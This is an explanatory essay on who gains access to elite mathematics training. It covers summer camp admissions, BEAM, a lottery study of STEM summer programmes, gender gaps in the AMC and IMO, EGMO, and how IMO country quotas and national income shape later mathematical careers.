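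The long deadline removes the time pressure of a contest, but it also makes having someone to ask more useful. Mathcamp's *Getting Started* allows applicants to learn new material from other people, books, websites and ChatGPT, as long as they list what they used. A student with a mathematician in the family or friends from a mathematics club can ask them to explain an unfamiliar topic. ChatGPT can now give anyone some of this help, which probably reduces that advantage. Mathcamp also asks for all rough work, which gives its readers some chance of telling an applicant's own ideas from borrowed ones.

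Other requirements favour trained students less directly:

- **Courses already taken.** Mathcamp expects applicants to have completed Precalculus, in school or on their own. Students on the usual American timetable reach it around grade 11, so those who can apply at 14 have normally skipped ahead, often with outside classes.
- **Recommendations.** PROMYS and Ross require a letter. A teacher who runs a mathematics club can describe how a student attacks a hard problem, while one who has only seen perfect algebra tests has less to say. Mathcamp dropped letters in 2024 and now asks only for the contact details of a reference.
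- **Essays and videos.** Ross asks for both, and Mathcamp uses a personal statement to judge who would benefit most. Students whose friends have been to a camp have a better idea of what to write.
- **Timing.** The 2026 deadlines fell between February 23 and March 8, so students had to hear of the camps by midwinter. A camp at Texas State University admits students in rounds from February and advises them to apply early.

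Mathcamp also lets past participants return every summer without reapplying. In 2024, 48 students did so, more than a third of the camp, according to *Canada/USA Mathcamp*, a guide from Pioneer Academics, which sells academic programmes to teenagers. The guide puts the acceptance rate below 8 percent. A student who is ready at 14 can attend for several summers, while one who discovers advanced mathematics at 17 must compete for the remaining places and can attend for one summer at most.

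These camps are more open than the olympiad to students without contest results. Mathcamp says that contest results correlate only weakly with admission, and that some of its students have won IMO gold medals while others have never taken the AMC. A student whose school doesn't host the AMC can therefore still get in. IMO contestants may have to choose between the camp and the olympiad, because under rules adopted in 2023, Mathcamp doesn't let anyone arrive within seven days of attending an international olympiad.

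How much these requirements favour trained students is unknown. Measuring this would require data on applicants' backgrounds and admission rates, but none of the three camps gives even its participants' income, gender or type of school alongside its admission and aid rules. A camp's aid budget gives a rough idea of how many participants come from poor families. Mathcamp reports awarding over $100,000 a year in scholarships, enough for about 13 full fees. Actual spending may be much higher, but if it is close to this minimum, few participants come from families poor enough to attend free. The Summer Science Program's *Fees and Financial Aid* reports that over half of the research camp's participants received some aid in 2026. Few of them need have been poor, because families with incomes of up to about $140,000 can qualify.

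### BEAM

Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics (BEAM) starts earlier and seeks out students through schools in New York and Los Angeles that serve low-income families. School staff nominate sixth-graders, who then take an admission test made of mathematical puzzles, according to BEAM's report on its 2016 summer. Children do not need to have taken an advanced course or have parents who know of the programme, but a teacher has to notice them, so BEAM depends on school staff much as the AMC does.

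BEAM is free. Students can attend a five-week day camp before grade 7 and a three-week residential camp before grade 8, with courses in subjects such as logic, number theory and combinatorics. BEAM then provides five years of Saturday classes and mentoring, and its staff help students choose a high school, find further summer camps and apply to college. The programme grew from 17 students in its first summer, in 2011, to about 180 a summer by 2018, according to the University of Illinois' *Adding new minds to math* (2018).

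Unlike the other camps, BEAM publishes detailed figures on its participants. In 2016, the median family income at its camp for sixth-graders was $25,000. According to BEAM's *Annual Report 2019*, 77 percent of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, 60 percent would be the first in their family to go to college, and 49 percent were girls. Girls made up only 23 percent of the olympiad students in Agarwal and Gaule's study. The two groups differ in age and many other ways, and BEAM may balance its intake, but the comparison shows that a programme can find about as many girls as boys who pass a mathematics test at twelve.

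BEAM's reported results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In its 2024 study, BEAM students were nearly 1.5 times as likely to major in a STEM subject as students who had stayed on the waiting list or turned down a place. Families who turn down a place may be less interested in mathematics, and students on the waiting list may have done worse on the puzzles, so some of the difference probably existed before the programme began. BEAM doesn't give the percentages behind the ratio.

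BEAM also tests students at its residential camp on AMC 8 problems. In 2024, the median student rose by nearly 10 percent in the national ranking in three weeks. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from getting used to the format. That year, 64 percent of BEAM's New York students entered high schools that BEAM places in its top category, which includes fewer than a tenth of the city's high schools. But these students had passed an admission test, and some would have reached such schools anyway.

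Dozens of BEAM students have gone on to advanced summer programmes, including Mathcamp and PROMYS, most of them on full scholarships. One student, Rawin, joined BEAM in 2018 and later attended both. This record is the strongest evidence that BEAM changes who reaches the other camps. Students like these can pass the entrance problems and use the aid once somebody has taught them proofs and told them where to apply. But BEAM has only 180 places a summer, in two cities, so it can send the other camps only a few such students.

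### A randomized trial of summer programmes

In *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2026) used a lottery to test summer programmes at an American university they describe only as an elite technical institution in the Northeast. The figures here come from the 2024 revision of their working paper, *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (2022).

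The university ran three free programmes for students about to start their last year of high school. One brought them to campus for six weeks of mathematics, science and humanities courses, and another for one week of engineering. The third lasted six months, mostly online, with a five-day visit. All three included information on applying to college, and the six-week programme offered individual counselling, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *From STEM to earn* (2026).

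Each year from 2014 to 2016, the university's outreach office screened the applications and sent 600 to 750 of the strongest to a committee, which scored and ranked them before the lottery. The committee considered grades, test scores, essays and letters, and whether a student's family, school or ethnic group was underrepresented in science. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* gives a total of 2,084 students in the trial. Of these, 35 percent were Black and 43 percent Hispanic. The students' average mathematics score was two standard deviations above the national mean.

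The university wanted its highest-ranked applicants to get a place in some programme. It therefore assigned them at random among the three programmes and assigned the others at random to the online programme or to no programme. This means that no highly ranked student was in the control group, and Cohodes and colleagues had to estimate the effect of the six-week programme in two steps:

six weeks vs. nothing = (six weeks vs. online) + (online vs. nothing)

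The first difference comes from the highest-ranked students and the second from the rest. Adding the two differences is valid only if the online programme helps both groups equally. In some results, it helped higher-rated students more, in which case the sum would understate the effect of the six-week programme.

The table gives intention-to-treat effects, which include the 13 to 23 percent of students who turned down their place. Gains are in percentage points.

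| Outcome | Control group | Online | One week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the host university | 6% | +4 | +6 to 8 | +15 to 17 |
| Bachelor's degree within six years | 77% | +4 | +9 | +2 |
| STEM degree within six years | 52% | +3 | +12 | +12 |

The programmes changed which colleges students chose but had little effect on whether they went, since 88 percent of the control group enrolled in a four-year college straight after school. Being offered an online place raised enrolment at elite colleges by 9 percentage points, and the residential programmes raised it by 13 to 16. The six-week programme moved students from other subjects into STEM degrees, mostly engineering, while the one-week programme mainly helped more students graduate.

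The 12-point gains in STEM degrees are statistically significant, but the online programme's 3-point gain is not. The direct comparison between residential and online places is also too imprecise to show that residential programmes work better.

Learning more mathematics seems to explain little of the effect. At the end of the summer, 93 percent of students planned a STEM major, whether or not they had been offered a place. Those offered a place did only slightly better on a calculus question, and their confidence did not measurably change. Their choice of where to apply changed most. Of the students offered the six-week programme, 78 percent applied to the host university, compared with 32 percent of the control group. The university also admitted 47 percent of the applicants from the six-week group and 19 percent of those from the control group. Cohodes and colleagues suspect that the university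 favoured applicants who had attended its own programme.

This mechanism makes it risky to apply the results to Mathcamp, PROMYS or Ross. Teenagers who have spent years in contest courses probably know about elite universities already, so a camp has less to change in their applications. But students who did not receive subsidized lunches gained more from the programmes than those who did, so the benefit does not necessarily shrink as family income rises. The trial did not measure contest results or research careers, and it does not show whether a summer of number theory makes a trained student a better mathematician.

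A mathematics camp could measure the effect of attending by holding a smaller lottery among applicants it considered equally qualified, then comparing the later paths of those admitted and those turned away. This would not lower its standards.

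## Girls in mathematics contests

Nearly as many girls as boys take the AMC, but boys earn almost all of the highest scores. Camps and scholarships that recruit from the top scorers therefore have few girls to choose from. Ellison and Swanson, who also compared similar schools, studied this gap first with a single year's results and later by following students through high school.

### Boys and girls on the AMC

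In 2007, girls made up 44 percent of the American students who took the AMC 12, but their share fell steadily as scores rose. The percentiles in the table are among test takers, not all students.

| Group on the 2007 AMC 12 | Students | Girls' share | Boys per girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took it | | 44% | 1.3 |
| 100 points or more | | 19% | 4.2 |
| 99th percentile (114 or more) | 1,112 | 14% | 6 |
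| 99.9th percentile (130.5 or more) | 206 | 10% | 9 |
| 136.5 points or more | 95 | 5% | 18 |
| Top 46 | 46 | 0% | |

A perfect 800 on the SAT's mathematics section is about as hard to get as 100 on the AMC 12, but the ratio of boys to girls was lower among students with a perfect SAT score, at 2.1 to 1. If girls at that level were only half as likely as boys to sit the AMC, that could explain the difference. Girls may also have had less training in problems beyond the school syllabus. The SAT's perfect scorers also include some weaker students, and girls make up a larger share of these than of the strongest.

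Differences in who takes the test are a much less convincing explanation for the gender gap at higher scores. For them to raise the ratio from 2.1 boys per girl to 9, girls capable of scoring 130 points would have to be about a quarter as likely as equally capable boys to take the test. Ellison and Swanson find that implausible because students this strong rarely skip the AMC.

Their argument covers only girls who have already had the training. A girl who never joined a mathematics club at twelve will probably not be able to score 130 points at seventeen, so she doesn't count as a high scorer who stayed away. Unequal entry at a young age can lead to unequal preparation later.

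### Girls at the strongest schools

In 2007, boys were the majority of high scorers at 122 of the 126 schools where at least eight students scored 100 points or more. Ellison and Swanson estimated that the probability of a high scorer being a girl averages 18 percent across schools, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Girls are about 13 percent of the high scorers at a school one standard deviation below the average, and 23 percent at a school one above. If both schools have five high-scoring boys a year, the first has 0.75 high-scoring girls and the second 1.5. The second school has twice as many, but this difference is small compared with the gap between boys and girls at either school.

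The school matters much more at 130 points. Ellison and Swanson grouped schools by how many of their students reached 100. The 842 schools with one to six such students together had 49 boys and no girls at 130 or above. The nine schools with more than 25 had 23 boys and eight girls, a fifth of the 115 boys and over half of the 14 girls at this level. If the 14 girls had been distributed at random among the high scorers, the chance of finding none at the 842 schools would have been roughly one in a thousand.

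Girls on the American international teams of 2007 and 2008 also tended to come from higher-ranked schools than the boys. Ellison and Swanson compared the boys on the IMO team with the girls on the team for the China Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, an international contest in which the United States has competed since 2007. The median girl's school ranked at the 99.3rd percentile of schools that offer the AMC, which puts it among the top 20 or so in the country. The median boy's school was at the 93rd percentile. Every girl had at least one schoolmate who qualified for the USAMO, while most of the boys had none. But the comparison covers only 13 girls and 10 boys, and the two groups were not equally strong. Everyone on the IMO team had ranked in the top 12 on the USAMO, while one of the girls on the China team had ranked about 170th. The AMC comparison is better evidence because the boys and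 girls in it had similar scores.

Ellison and Swanson infer that the United States fails to develop most girls with extreme mathematical ability. Boys with such ability live in ordinary towns too, and girls with it are unlikely to live only near the top 20 schools. Parents of very talented girls may be more likely than parents of such boys to seek out an elite school, but Ellison and Swanson doubt that this leaves few able girls elsewhere.

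The concentration of girls at strong schools could also arise if fewer girls than boys have extreme ability. Ellison and Swanson describe a model in which achievement is the sum of ability and teaching, and boys' ability varies more. In the invented example below, girls and boys have the same average ability, but the spread is 10 percent smaller among girls. The cutoff is 3.5 standard deviations above average, and a strong school raises every student's achievement by one standard deviation.

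| School | Boys above the cutoff, per 100,000 | Girls above the cutoff, per 100,000 | Boys per girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Strong | 621 | 274 | 2.3 |

In this example, strong schools treat girls and boys alike, but successful girls are still more concentrated in them than successful boys are. The same pattern would appear if girls were slightly less prepared on average. So the concentration cannot show whether girls at ordinary schools have less ability, preparation or encouragement.

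Even so, the model supports the claim that many girls are missed. In the example, an ordinary school brings 5 girls in 100,000 above the cutoff and a strong one brings 274. The model does not support the idea that better schools would close the gap. The real data suggest the same. If every school had the nine strongest schools' ratio of 23 boys to eight girls, there would have been about 40 girls at 130 points instead of 14, alongside the 115 boys. Boys would still have outnumbered girls by almost three to one, though this estimate is based on only eight girls.

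### The gap during high school

*Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement* (Ellison and Swanson, 2023) links individual students' AMC scores across years from 1999 to 2007. Girls made up only 30.5 percent of the top 5,000 ninth graders, and their share fell to 21.8 percent by twelfth grade. In the top 500, it fell from 18 to 12 percent. Girls made up only 8.4 percent of the top 50 in ninth grade, so most of the gap at the very top develops before high school or in its first months.

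Students who start behind seldom catch up. Only about 5 percent of the twelfth-graders in the top 50 had ranked outside the top 1,000 in ninth grade, although Ellison and Swanson could not find a ninth-grade score for another 35 percent. Students also have to improve a lot to keep the same rank within their grade. The 500th-best ninth-grader ranked about 8,350th among students of all grades, and had to rise to about 3,230th to stay 500th in tenth grade.

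Girls' share of the top 5,000 fell by about 3 percentage points a year. Ellison and Swanson split this change into parts:

- **Climbing.** Fewer girls than boys with the same lower rank moved up into the top 5,000. This alone would have cut girls' share by 3.6 points a year.
- **Staying.** Girls already in the top 5,000 who took the test again were less likely to keep their place, which cost 1.2 points.
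- **Entering.** Girls were scarcer among high scorers who had not taken part the year before, which cost 1.1 points.
- **Dropping out.** More girls than boys stopped taking the test, which cost 0.4 points.

A fifth component works in the other direction. Among tenth-graders, girls were 26 percent of the top 5,000 but 40 percent of the students ranked from 5,001 to 20,000. If boys and girls had moved up at equal rates, students moving up from below would have raised girls' share by about 3.5 percentage points a year.

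Ellison and Swanson probably overstate their case when they conclude that girls' slower improvement is the main reason the gap widens, because AMC scores are partly luck. If a boy and a girl both rank 6,000th, the girl is somewhat more likely to be a weaker student who had a good day, since girls are scarcer at higher levels. On average, she will do worse than the boy the next year. Girls would therefore seem to climb less often than boys of the same rank even if nobody's true standing had changed. This effect would inflate the 3.6 points lost through climbing and make the 3.5-point gain unrealistic. It cannot explain why girls' share falls from ninth grade to twelfth, though, because luck affects scores in every grade.

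The gender gap in dropping out appears mainly near the end of school. Among students in the top 5,000 with the same eleventh-grade rank, girls were 4.5 percentage points more likely than boys to skip the test in twelfth grade. The difference was close to zero between ninth and tenth grade. Twelfth-grade results arrive too late for college applications, so students who compete mainly for their applications have little reason to continue. In the top 500, girls were not measurably more likely than boys to drop out.

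### Missing the cutoff

Ellison and Swanson also tested whether girls react more strongly than boys to a disappointing score. For most good students, the obvious goal is to qualify for the AIME. Students just below and just above the cutoff are almost equally able, so if those just below it drop out at a higher rate, the difference should reflect the effect of failing to qualify.

The AMC's scoring complicates this comparison. In most of the years studied, a student could score exactly 120 on the AMC 10, the usual cutoff, only by answering all 25 questions and getting 20 right. The next score down, 119.5, required answering 18 questions and getting 17 right. Students just above and just below the cutoff therefore differed in their willingness to guess, so Ellison and Swanson adjusted for the number of questions answered.

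Failing to qualify made boys 3.7 percentage points more likely to drop out the next year, and girls 5.6 points. A more flexible method gave 3.4 points for boys and 4.2 for girls, a difference that chance could easily explain. In 2019, Thomas Buser and Huaiping Yuan found a much larger difference in the Dutch olympiad, where the effect was about 1 point for boys and 11 for girls. But the American data cover roughly 100 times as many students and rule out a difference that large in the AMC.

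Narrowly missing a cutoff discourages both girls and boys, and it may discourage girls slightly more. That difference, one or two points among students close to one cutoff, can explain only a small part of the widening gap. Contest organizers could still keep some good students, both girls and boys, by encouraging those who just missed the cutoff.

### Competitive pressure

In Madrid's Concurso de Primavera, a mathematics contest for students aged about 10 to 17, the share of girls falls from each stage to the next. *Competitive Pressure Widens the Gender Gap in Performance* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2016) covers the 2014 contest, which about 40,000 students from 453 schools entered. Students first took a test at their own school, where teachers chose up to five from each age group for a final at a university. Girls were 44 percent of entrants, 34 percent of the roughly 2,800 finalists and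 13 percent of the 146 prizewinners. They won 28 percent of the prizes in the youngest age group and none in the oldest.

Both tests had 25 multiple-choice questions, with five points for a right answer, one for a blank and none for a wrong answer. Iriberri and Rey-Biel had scores from both stages for about 1,800 finalists. The girls among them had slightly better school grades in mathematics than the boys, though the difference could have been due to chance. They scored 4.9 points lower than the boys in the first stage and 7.3 points lower in the final. In the final, the girls fell further behind in right answers and left more questions blank, but they did not give more wrong answers.

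Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute the extra 2.4 points to pressure, which rises because the opponents are stronger and the prizes closer. They also looked for several other causes. They found no sign that teachers discriminated, since boys and girls with the same first-stage score were equally likely to reach the final. Girls who qualified were no more likely than boys to skip the final. The final was harder, but the gender gap was larger on its easier questions than on its hard ones.

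Luck may also explain part of the result. Teachers chose the finalists mostly by their first-stage scores. As on the AMC, if fewer girls than boys are strong contest solvers, girls with a given score will have been lucky a little more often. Their scores would then drop more than boys' in the final, even without any pressure. When Iriberri and Rey-Biel matched 576 girls with 576 boys on first-stage performance, the gap widened by even more, as this explanation predicts. The abstract of the published version, also called *Competitive Pressure Widens the Gender Gap in Performance*, adds selection to the explanations ruled out.

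The final differed from the first stage in other ways too. It took place on a Saturday on an unfamiliar campus, and the organizers, rather than the students' own teachers, graded it. Any of these changes might affect boys and girls differently.

Other contests show the opposite pattern. Cotton, McIntyre and Price, in *The Gender Gap Cracks Under Pressure*, studied mathematics contests with several rounds and found that boys outperformed girls of similar ability only in the first round. The boys' advantage did not return after a two-week break. Cotton and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the design of the contest and the task. The two studies differ in an important way, since rounds in a series are not necessarily the stages of an elimination contest with rising stakes. But together they make it unsafe to assume that girls generally do worse under pressure.

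### Girls at the IMO

Girls make up a far smaller share of contestants at the IMO than in the early rounds of national contests. The table uses the counts in IMO's *Results* and starts with single years for which the records are complete. For many years before 2005, the organizers do not know the gender of at least a fifth of the contestants. For 2004, for example, IMO's *Timeline* lists 351 boys and 37 girls among 486 contestants, leaving 98 whose gender is unknown.

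| Year or period | Contestants | Girls | Girls' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 186 | 8 | 4.3% |
| 1988 | 268 | 17 | 6.3% |
| 2001 | 473 | 33 | 7.0% |
| 2007–2011 | 2,699 | 267 | 9.9% |
| 2012–2016 | 2,813 | 282 | 10.0% |
| 2017–2021 | 3,065 | 306 | 10.0% |
| 2022–2025 | 2,446 | 285 | 11.7% |

The share of girls among IMO contestants more than doubled between 1983 and 2008, when it reached 10.3 percent, and then barely changed for over a decade. Its recent high was 13.3 percent in 2024, when 81 girls competed, and it fell to 11 percent in 2025. The IMO's tables do not yet include the number of girls for 2026.

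Some of the early rise in girls' share of contestants may come from new countries joining the IMO, which grew from 49 countries in 1988 to 97 in 2008. If newcomers send more girls than established teams, the overall share can rise without any change within a country. The strongest countries send fewer girls than the rest. Between 1998 and 2008, girls were 6.8 percent of contestants from a group of high-scoring countries and at least 7.9 percent of all contestants.

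The figures for high-scoring countries come from a 2008 comparison of olympiad teams by Titu Andreescu, Joseph Gallian, Jonathan Kane and Janet Mertz. They emphasized the extremes in the last decade of their data, when girls held 24 percent of the places on the teams of Yugoslavia and its successor, Serbia and Montenegro, while Iran, Japan and Poland sent only boys. Andreescu and his co-authors concluded that girls with exceptional talent exist and that many countries fail to find and train them. The United States sent no girl in its first 24 years at the IMO. By 2008, three girls had held five of its 224 places, since two of them went twice.

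Ellison and Swanson interpret the same data differently. A country that sent a full team every year from 1998 to 2008 filled 66 places. Girls held 4.6 of these on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7 between countries. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 2.1. After removing the variation due to chance, they estimate that girls' share averages about 6.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, and almost no country comes near half.

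A country one standard deviation above the average sends nearly three times as many girls as one a standard deviation below it. This may overstate the differences between countries, because one strong girl can fill a place three or four years running. The gap is still large enough that a country that sends no girls can reasonably hope to do as well as its neighbours, though no country's record shows how to reach equal numbers of girls and boys.

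### Explanations for the gap

Four explanations come up often, and they make different predictions about where the gap should be large.

| Explanation | Prediction for countries | Prediction for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Boys' ability varies more than girls' | Similar gaps everywhere at the same level of difficulty | Boys ahead in every school, most of all where teaching is weak |
| Culture | Smaller gaps where girls have more equal opportunities, and changes over time | Gaps that vary with local attitudes and teachers |
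| Confidence | Larger gaps where contests reward leaving a question blank or depend on one result | Smaller gaps where teachers urge girls to enter and continue |
| Taste for competition | Smaller gaps where students can reach advanced mathematics without contests | Smaller gaps where schools teach advanced mathematics in class |

The first explanation, often called the greater male variability hypothesis, holds that boys and girls have the same average but that boys are more common at both extremes. This fits the evidence that the ratio of boys to girls rises with the score and that boys lead almost everywhere. It does not by itself explain why the gap widens between ninth and twelfth grade, which Ellison and Swanson argue is hard to reconcile with a simple biological difference that stays constant over time. Unequal training can also widen the spread of boys' scores, since intensive coaching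 for a few boys would produce more very high scores. Scores measure achievement, and nobody has measured how widely ability varies before training.

Culture should produce clear differences between countries, but the evidence for these is mixed. Ellison and Swanson compared the number of girls that 91 countries sent to the IMO from 2006 to 2008 with an index of gender equality, and found no reliable relationship. Janet Hyde and Janet Mertz, using more years and only the strongest countries, found that more equal countries sent more girls. Restricting the comparison to strong countries removes some that rank high on equality but send few girls, so the result depends partly on which countries are included. An index of pay and political power may also be a poor measure of girls' access to mathematics coaching.

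Blank answers provide some direct evidence on confidence. On the 2007 AMC 12, a third of the girls with 24 right answers left the remaining question blank, compared with 13 percent of the boys. Girls in the Madrid contest also left more blanks than boys. This reluctance to guess may come from dislike of risk as much as from lack of confidence, and it cannot explain the whole gender gap in either contest. In Madrid, girls got a smaller proportion of their answers right in the final than in the first stage, even after Iriberri and Rey-Biel allowed for the blanks.

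Girls do better relative to boys on tests that are not contests, as one would expect if they dislike competition itself. The ratio of boys to girls is half as high at 800 on the SAT math section as at 100 on the AMC 12. But almost as many girls as boys enter the AMC, so the dislike would have to affect how much they prepare rather than whether they enter. Many girls may also have better uses for their time, since a girl who excels at several subjects gives up more by preparing for mathematics contests. Equal numbers of boys and girls get a perfect score on the SAT's reading section, and more girls than boys do on the writing section.

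Ellison and Swanson suggest another possible explanation for the pattern across schools. Ordinary classes rarely cover contest mathematics, so a student has to ask for something extra, join a team or study alone. If girls are less likely to press their school for special treatment, or more sensitive to being the only girl in the room, they will fall behind most at schools with no established group to join, whereas a school with dozens of high scorers already has one. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it is unusually easy to test. An organizer could start mathematics teams for girls at randomly chosen schools and, a few years later, compare the number of girls who reach high scores there with the number at other schools.

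### The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad

The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) is the largest attempt to change girls' circumstances directly. It began in Cambridge in 2012, modelled on the China Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. Its founders wanted more girls to experience an international contest, since few could do so at the IMO. Each country chooses a team of up to four girls, normally from its national olympiad and training camps, so they have already passed the early selection stages. Countries outside Europe can take part as guests.

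In 2026, 67 countries competed at the EGMO in Bordeaux, according to New Zealand's olympiad organizers in *2026 EGMO Results* (2026). With four places per country, up to 268 girls could compete, nearly four times the number at the 2025 IMO. The reserved places also give a country a reason to look for girls and train them, even if none is close to making its IMO team. According to IMO, the Mirzakhani Prize is awarded each year to the best female IMO contestant in each of five regions, but this recognizes only girls who have already made an IMO team.

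Girls made up 9.9 percent of IMO contestants in the five years before the first EGMO in 2012 and 10.0 percent in each of the next two five-year periods. The number of girls grew from 267 to 306, but only because the IMO as a whole grew. If EGMO had prepared many girls for the IMO, their share should have risen by the second half of the decade, because a girl who was 14 at the first EGMO could have competed at the IMO until about 2016.

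The rise to 11.7 percent in 2022–2025 may be a delayed effect of EGMO, since countries joined it gradually and training programmes take time to build. It may also be chance. The difference from 2007–2011 is about two standard errors. This overstates the evidence, because many contestants return the next year and the counts are therefore not independent.

None of this settles whether EGMO works. Girls' share might have fallen without it, for instance if intensive coaching had spread faster among boys. National training programmes, online courses and the mix of countries at the IMO were also changing in these years. Countries joined EGMO at different times, which allows a better test. If girls' share of a country's IMO places rises after it joins, relative to countries that have not yet joined, EGMO becomes a more likely cause. That comparison could still mislead, because a country may join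 just when its organizers start to take girls' training more seriously.

Another reason a girls' contest might do little for the IMO is that the best six students in a large country are far ahead of the rest. Only one girl on the American teams for the China Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in 2007 and 2008 had ranked in the top 24 on the USAMO, and she was already on the IMO team. Many EGMO contestants also find its problems very hard. In 2026, New Zealand placed 44th of 67 teams with 31 of 168 possible points, so more than a third of the teams earned less than a fifth of the points. A single contest cannot make up for years of missing preparation, though training for it might help a younger girl.

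EGMO may have other benefits that do not show up in the makeup of IMO teams, such as keeping girls in mathematics or introducing them to one another. It also helps scholarships and camps find able girls. A programme that contacts only IMO contestants will reach about 70 girls a year worldwide, while one that also contacts EGMO teams can reach several times as many without lowering its own entrance standard.

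## Country of origin at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO gives every country the same number of places, whether it has 400,000 people or 1.4 billion, so a student's chance of taking part depends heavily on nationality. Contestants from poor countries are also much less likely to become mathematicians than those from rich countries with the same score.

### Places per million teenagers

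The table below compares five countries, assuming each sends a full team of six. The populations are rounded estimates of the number of people aged 15 to 19. The last column shows how far above average a country's sixth-best student would be if achievement followed the same bell curve everywhere.

| Country | People aged 15–19 | IMO places per million | Sixth-best student, in standard deviations above average |
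|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 24,000 | 250 | 3.5 |
| Mongolia | 300,000 | 20 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | 4 million | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| United States | 22 million | 0.27 | 5.0 |
| India | 125 million | 0.05 | 5.3 |

Iceland has about 5,000 times as many places per teenager as India. The world has roughly 650 million people of this age, and the 2026 contest had 666 contestants, an average of about one place per million. Each country's number of places per million is therefore close to its representation ratio.

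The quota makes it easier for students from small countries to take part, but not to win, because the standard for a medal is the same for everyone. Suppose one teenager in a million is good enough for a gold medal. India would have about 125 such students but could send only six, while Iceland would usually have none. The IMO's records therefore omit many students from large countries who could have won medals. The seventh-best student in the United States, for example, would very probably win a medal, but a recruiter who works from lists of medallists will not find that student.

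The quota also reduces the advantage of a large population. The United States chooses its team from about 70 times as many teenagers as Mongolia does, but in this model its sixth member is only 0.9 standard deviations better than Mongolia's. If Mongolia's training raised achievement by that much more than American training did, the two teams would be equally strong. Nobody has checked that achievement follows a bell curve this far from the average, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest why a small country with a good programme can compete with much larger ones.

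Rich countries still have far more than their share of places. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied everyone who competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. High-income countries supplied 48 percent of the contestants but have about 15 percent of the world's people, which gives them a representation ratio of 3.2. Many rich countries are small and benefit from the quota, while many poor countries sent nobody. When the study came out, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each with more than 20 million people, had never taken part.

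Contestants from low-income countries who reached the IMO scored slightly better than the rest. They averaged about 3 points more than contestants from high-income countries, who averaged 16 out of 42, and they were 9 percentage points more likely to win a medal. The low-income group, based on the World Bank's classification for 2000, includes Vietnam and India, which both take the contest seriously. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that these students may also have more to gain from a medal. In those years, a country's poverty apparently affected whether it sent a team more than it affected how well the team did.

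### Countries above and below prediction

Among countries that compete, population and income predict results only moderately well. *Medal Factories* (Agarwal, Gaule and Lee, 2025) found that they explain about half of the variation between countries in the international science olympiads, and about the same in Olympic sports.

Several countries did consistently worse than predicted, particularly in Africa and the Middle East. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these countries could make much better use of their talent. That is plausible, but population and income explain half of the variation. The other half reflects everything else, such as wars, school quality and the number of years a country has competed, and an olympiad committee can do little about most of these factors.

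Countries that do well in the science olympiads also tend to do well at the Summer Olympics, which the quality of mathematics teaching can hardly explain. Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open, but some countries may be better at finding promising teenagers early and paying for years of training in any field.

Country rankings at the IMO change slowly. *From Medals to Momentum* (Lee, 2025) compares rankings in the early 2000s with those about 20 years later. Of the countries that began in the top third, 90 percent were still there. Only 10.7 percent of the middle third had risen to the top third, including France, Italy and Mongolia. These may be the only three, since three out of 28 countries is 10.7 percent. But 40 percent of the bottom third had risen to the middle third, including the Philippines and Tunisia.

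Some of the movement at the bottom of the ranking may come from new teams, since the IMO gained 20 between 2008 and 2026. If new teams start near the bottom, established countries move up the ranking without improving their results. Weak new teams can also increase the number of medals that other countries win, because about half of all contestants get a medal. Points are a better guide to improvement than ranks or medals, and Lee finds that later contestants from the countries that rose were also more likely to get high scores.

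These later contestants were also more likely to study abroad and to attend one of the world's top 100 universities. A better olympiad programme may have helped them do so, since a medal helps with admission and coaches learn which universities offer funding. But a country that becomes richer can afford both better coaching and more foreign study. Comparing these results with those of similar countries whose IMO results did not improve would help to separate the two explanations.

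### Mongolia's programme

Mongolia, with about 3.5 million people, is the most surprising of the countries that reached the top third. In *Tiny Nation, Big Talent*, Korydova and Kruglik describe how it rose over several decades to finish in the top 20 two years in a row, ahead of much larger and richer countries. They attribute this to searching for talent early and among many children, free training open to all kinds of students, and former medallists who return as mentors.

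Each of these acts at a different stage of selection. An early, wide search reaches children who would not otherwise have heard of a contest. Free training removes the cost of preparation, which can be thousands of dollars for an American family. Former medallists know what competing at the IMO involves, and a country that has never won a medal has nobody with that experience. This may help explain why rankings change so little, since each successful team supplies coaches for later ones.

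A case study of one successful country is weak evidence about which of these steps mattered. Other countries may have taken the same steps and stayed in the middle of the ranking without anyone writing a case study about them. Mongolia's programme also took decades to produce these results, so a government or donor that copied it should not expect medals within a few years.

### Equal scores and unequal careers

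Agarwal and Gaule mainly wanted to know what happened to contestants after the IMO. Their sample has 4,710 people, and for those who competed more than once they used only their last year. They searched for each person in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates, and in MathSciNet, which records mathematics publications and citations. About 22 percent of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics.

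The country a contestant represented stands in for the country of origin. To compare people who were equally good as teenagers, Agarwal and Gaule fitted an equation of this form:

outcome = b × IMO score + effect of the country's income group + effect of the contest year

An income group's effect is the average difference between its contestants and contestants from high-income countries who had the same score in the same year. The table converts the estimates for publications and citations into exact percentages.

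| Outcome | Average, high-income countries | Low-income | Lower middle-income | Upper middle-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 26% | −15 points | −10 points | −4 points |
| Doctorate from a top-10 school | 8% | −3 points | −2 points | −3 points |
| Mathematics publications | | −29% | −18% | −8% |
| Citations | | −43% | −27% | −16% |

Among contestants with the same score, about 26 percent of those from high-income countries earned a doctorate in mathematics, compared with about 11 percent of those from low-income countries. Each extra IMO point raised the chance of a doctorate by about 1.1 percentage points. A contestant from a low-income country therefore needed about 14 more points, or two complete problems, to be as likely to earn a doctorate as a contestant from a high-income country.

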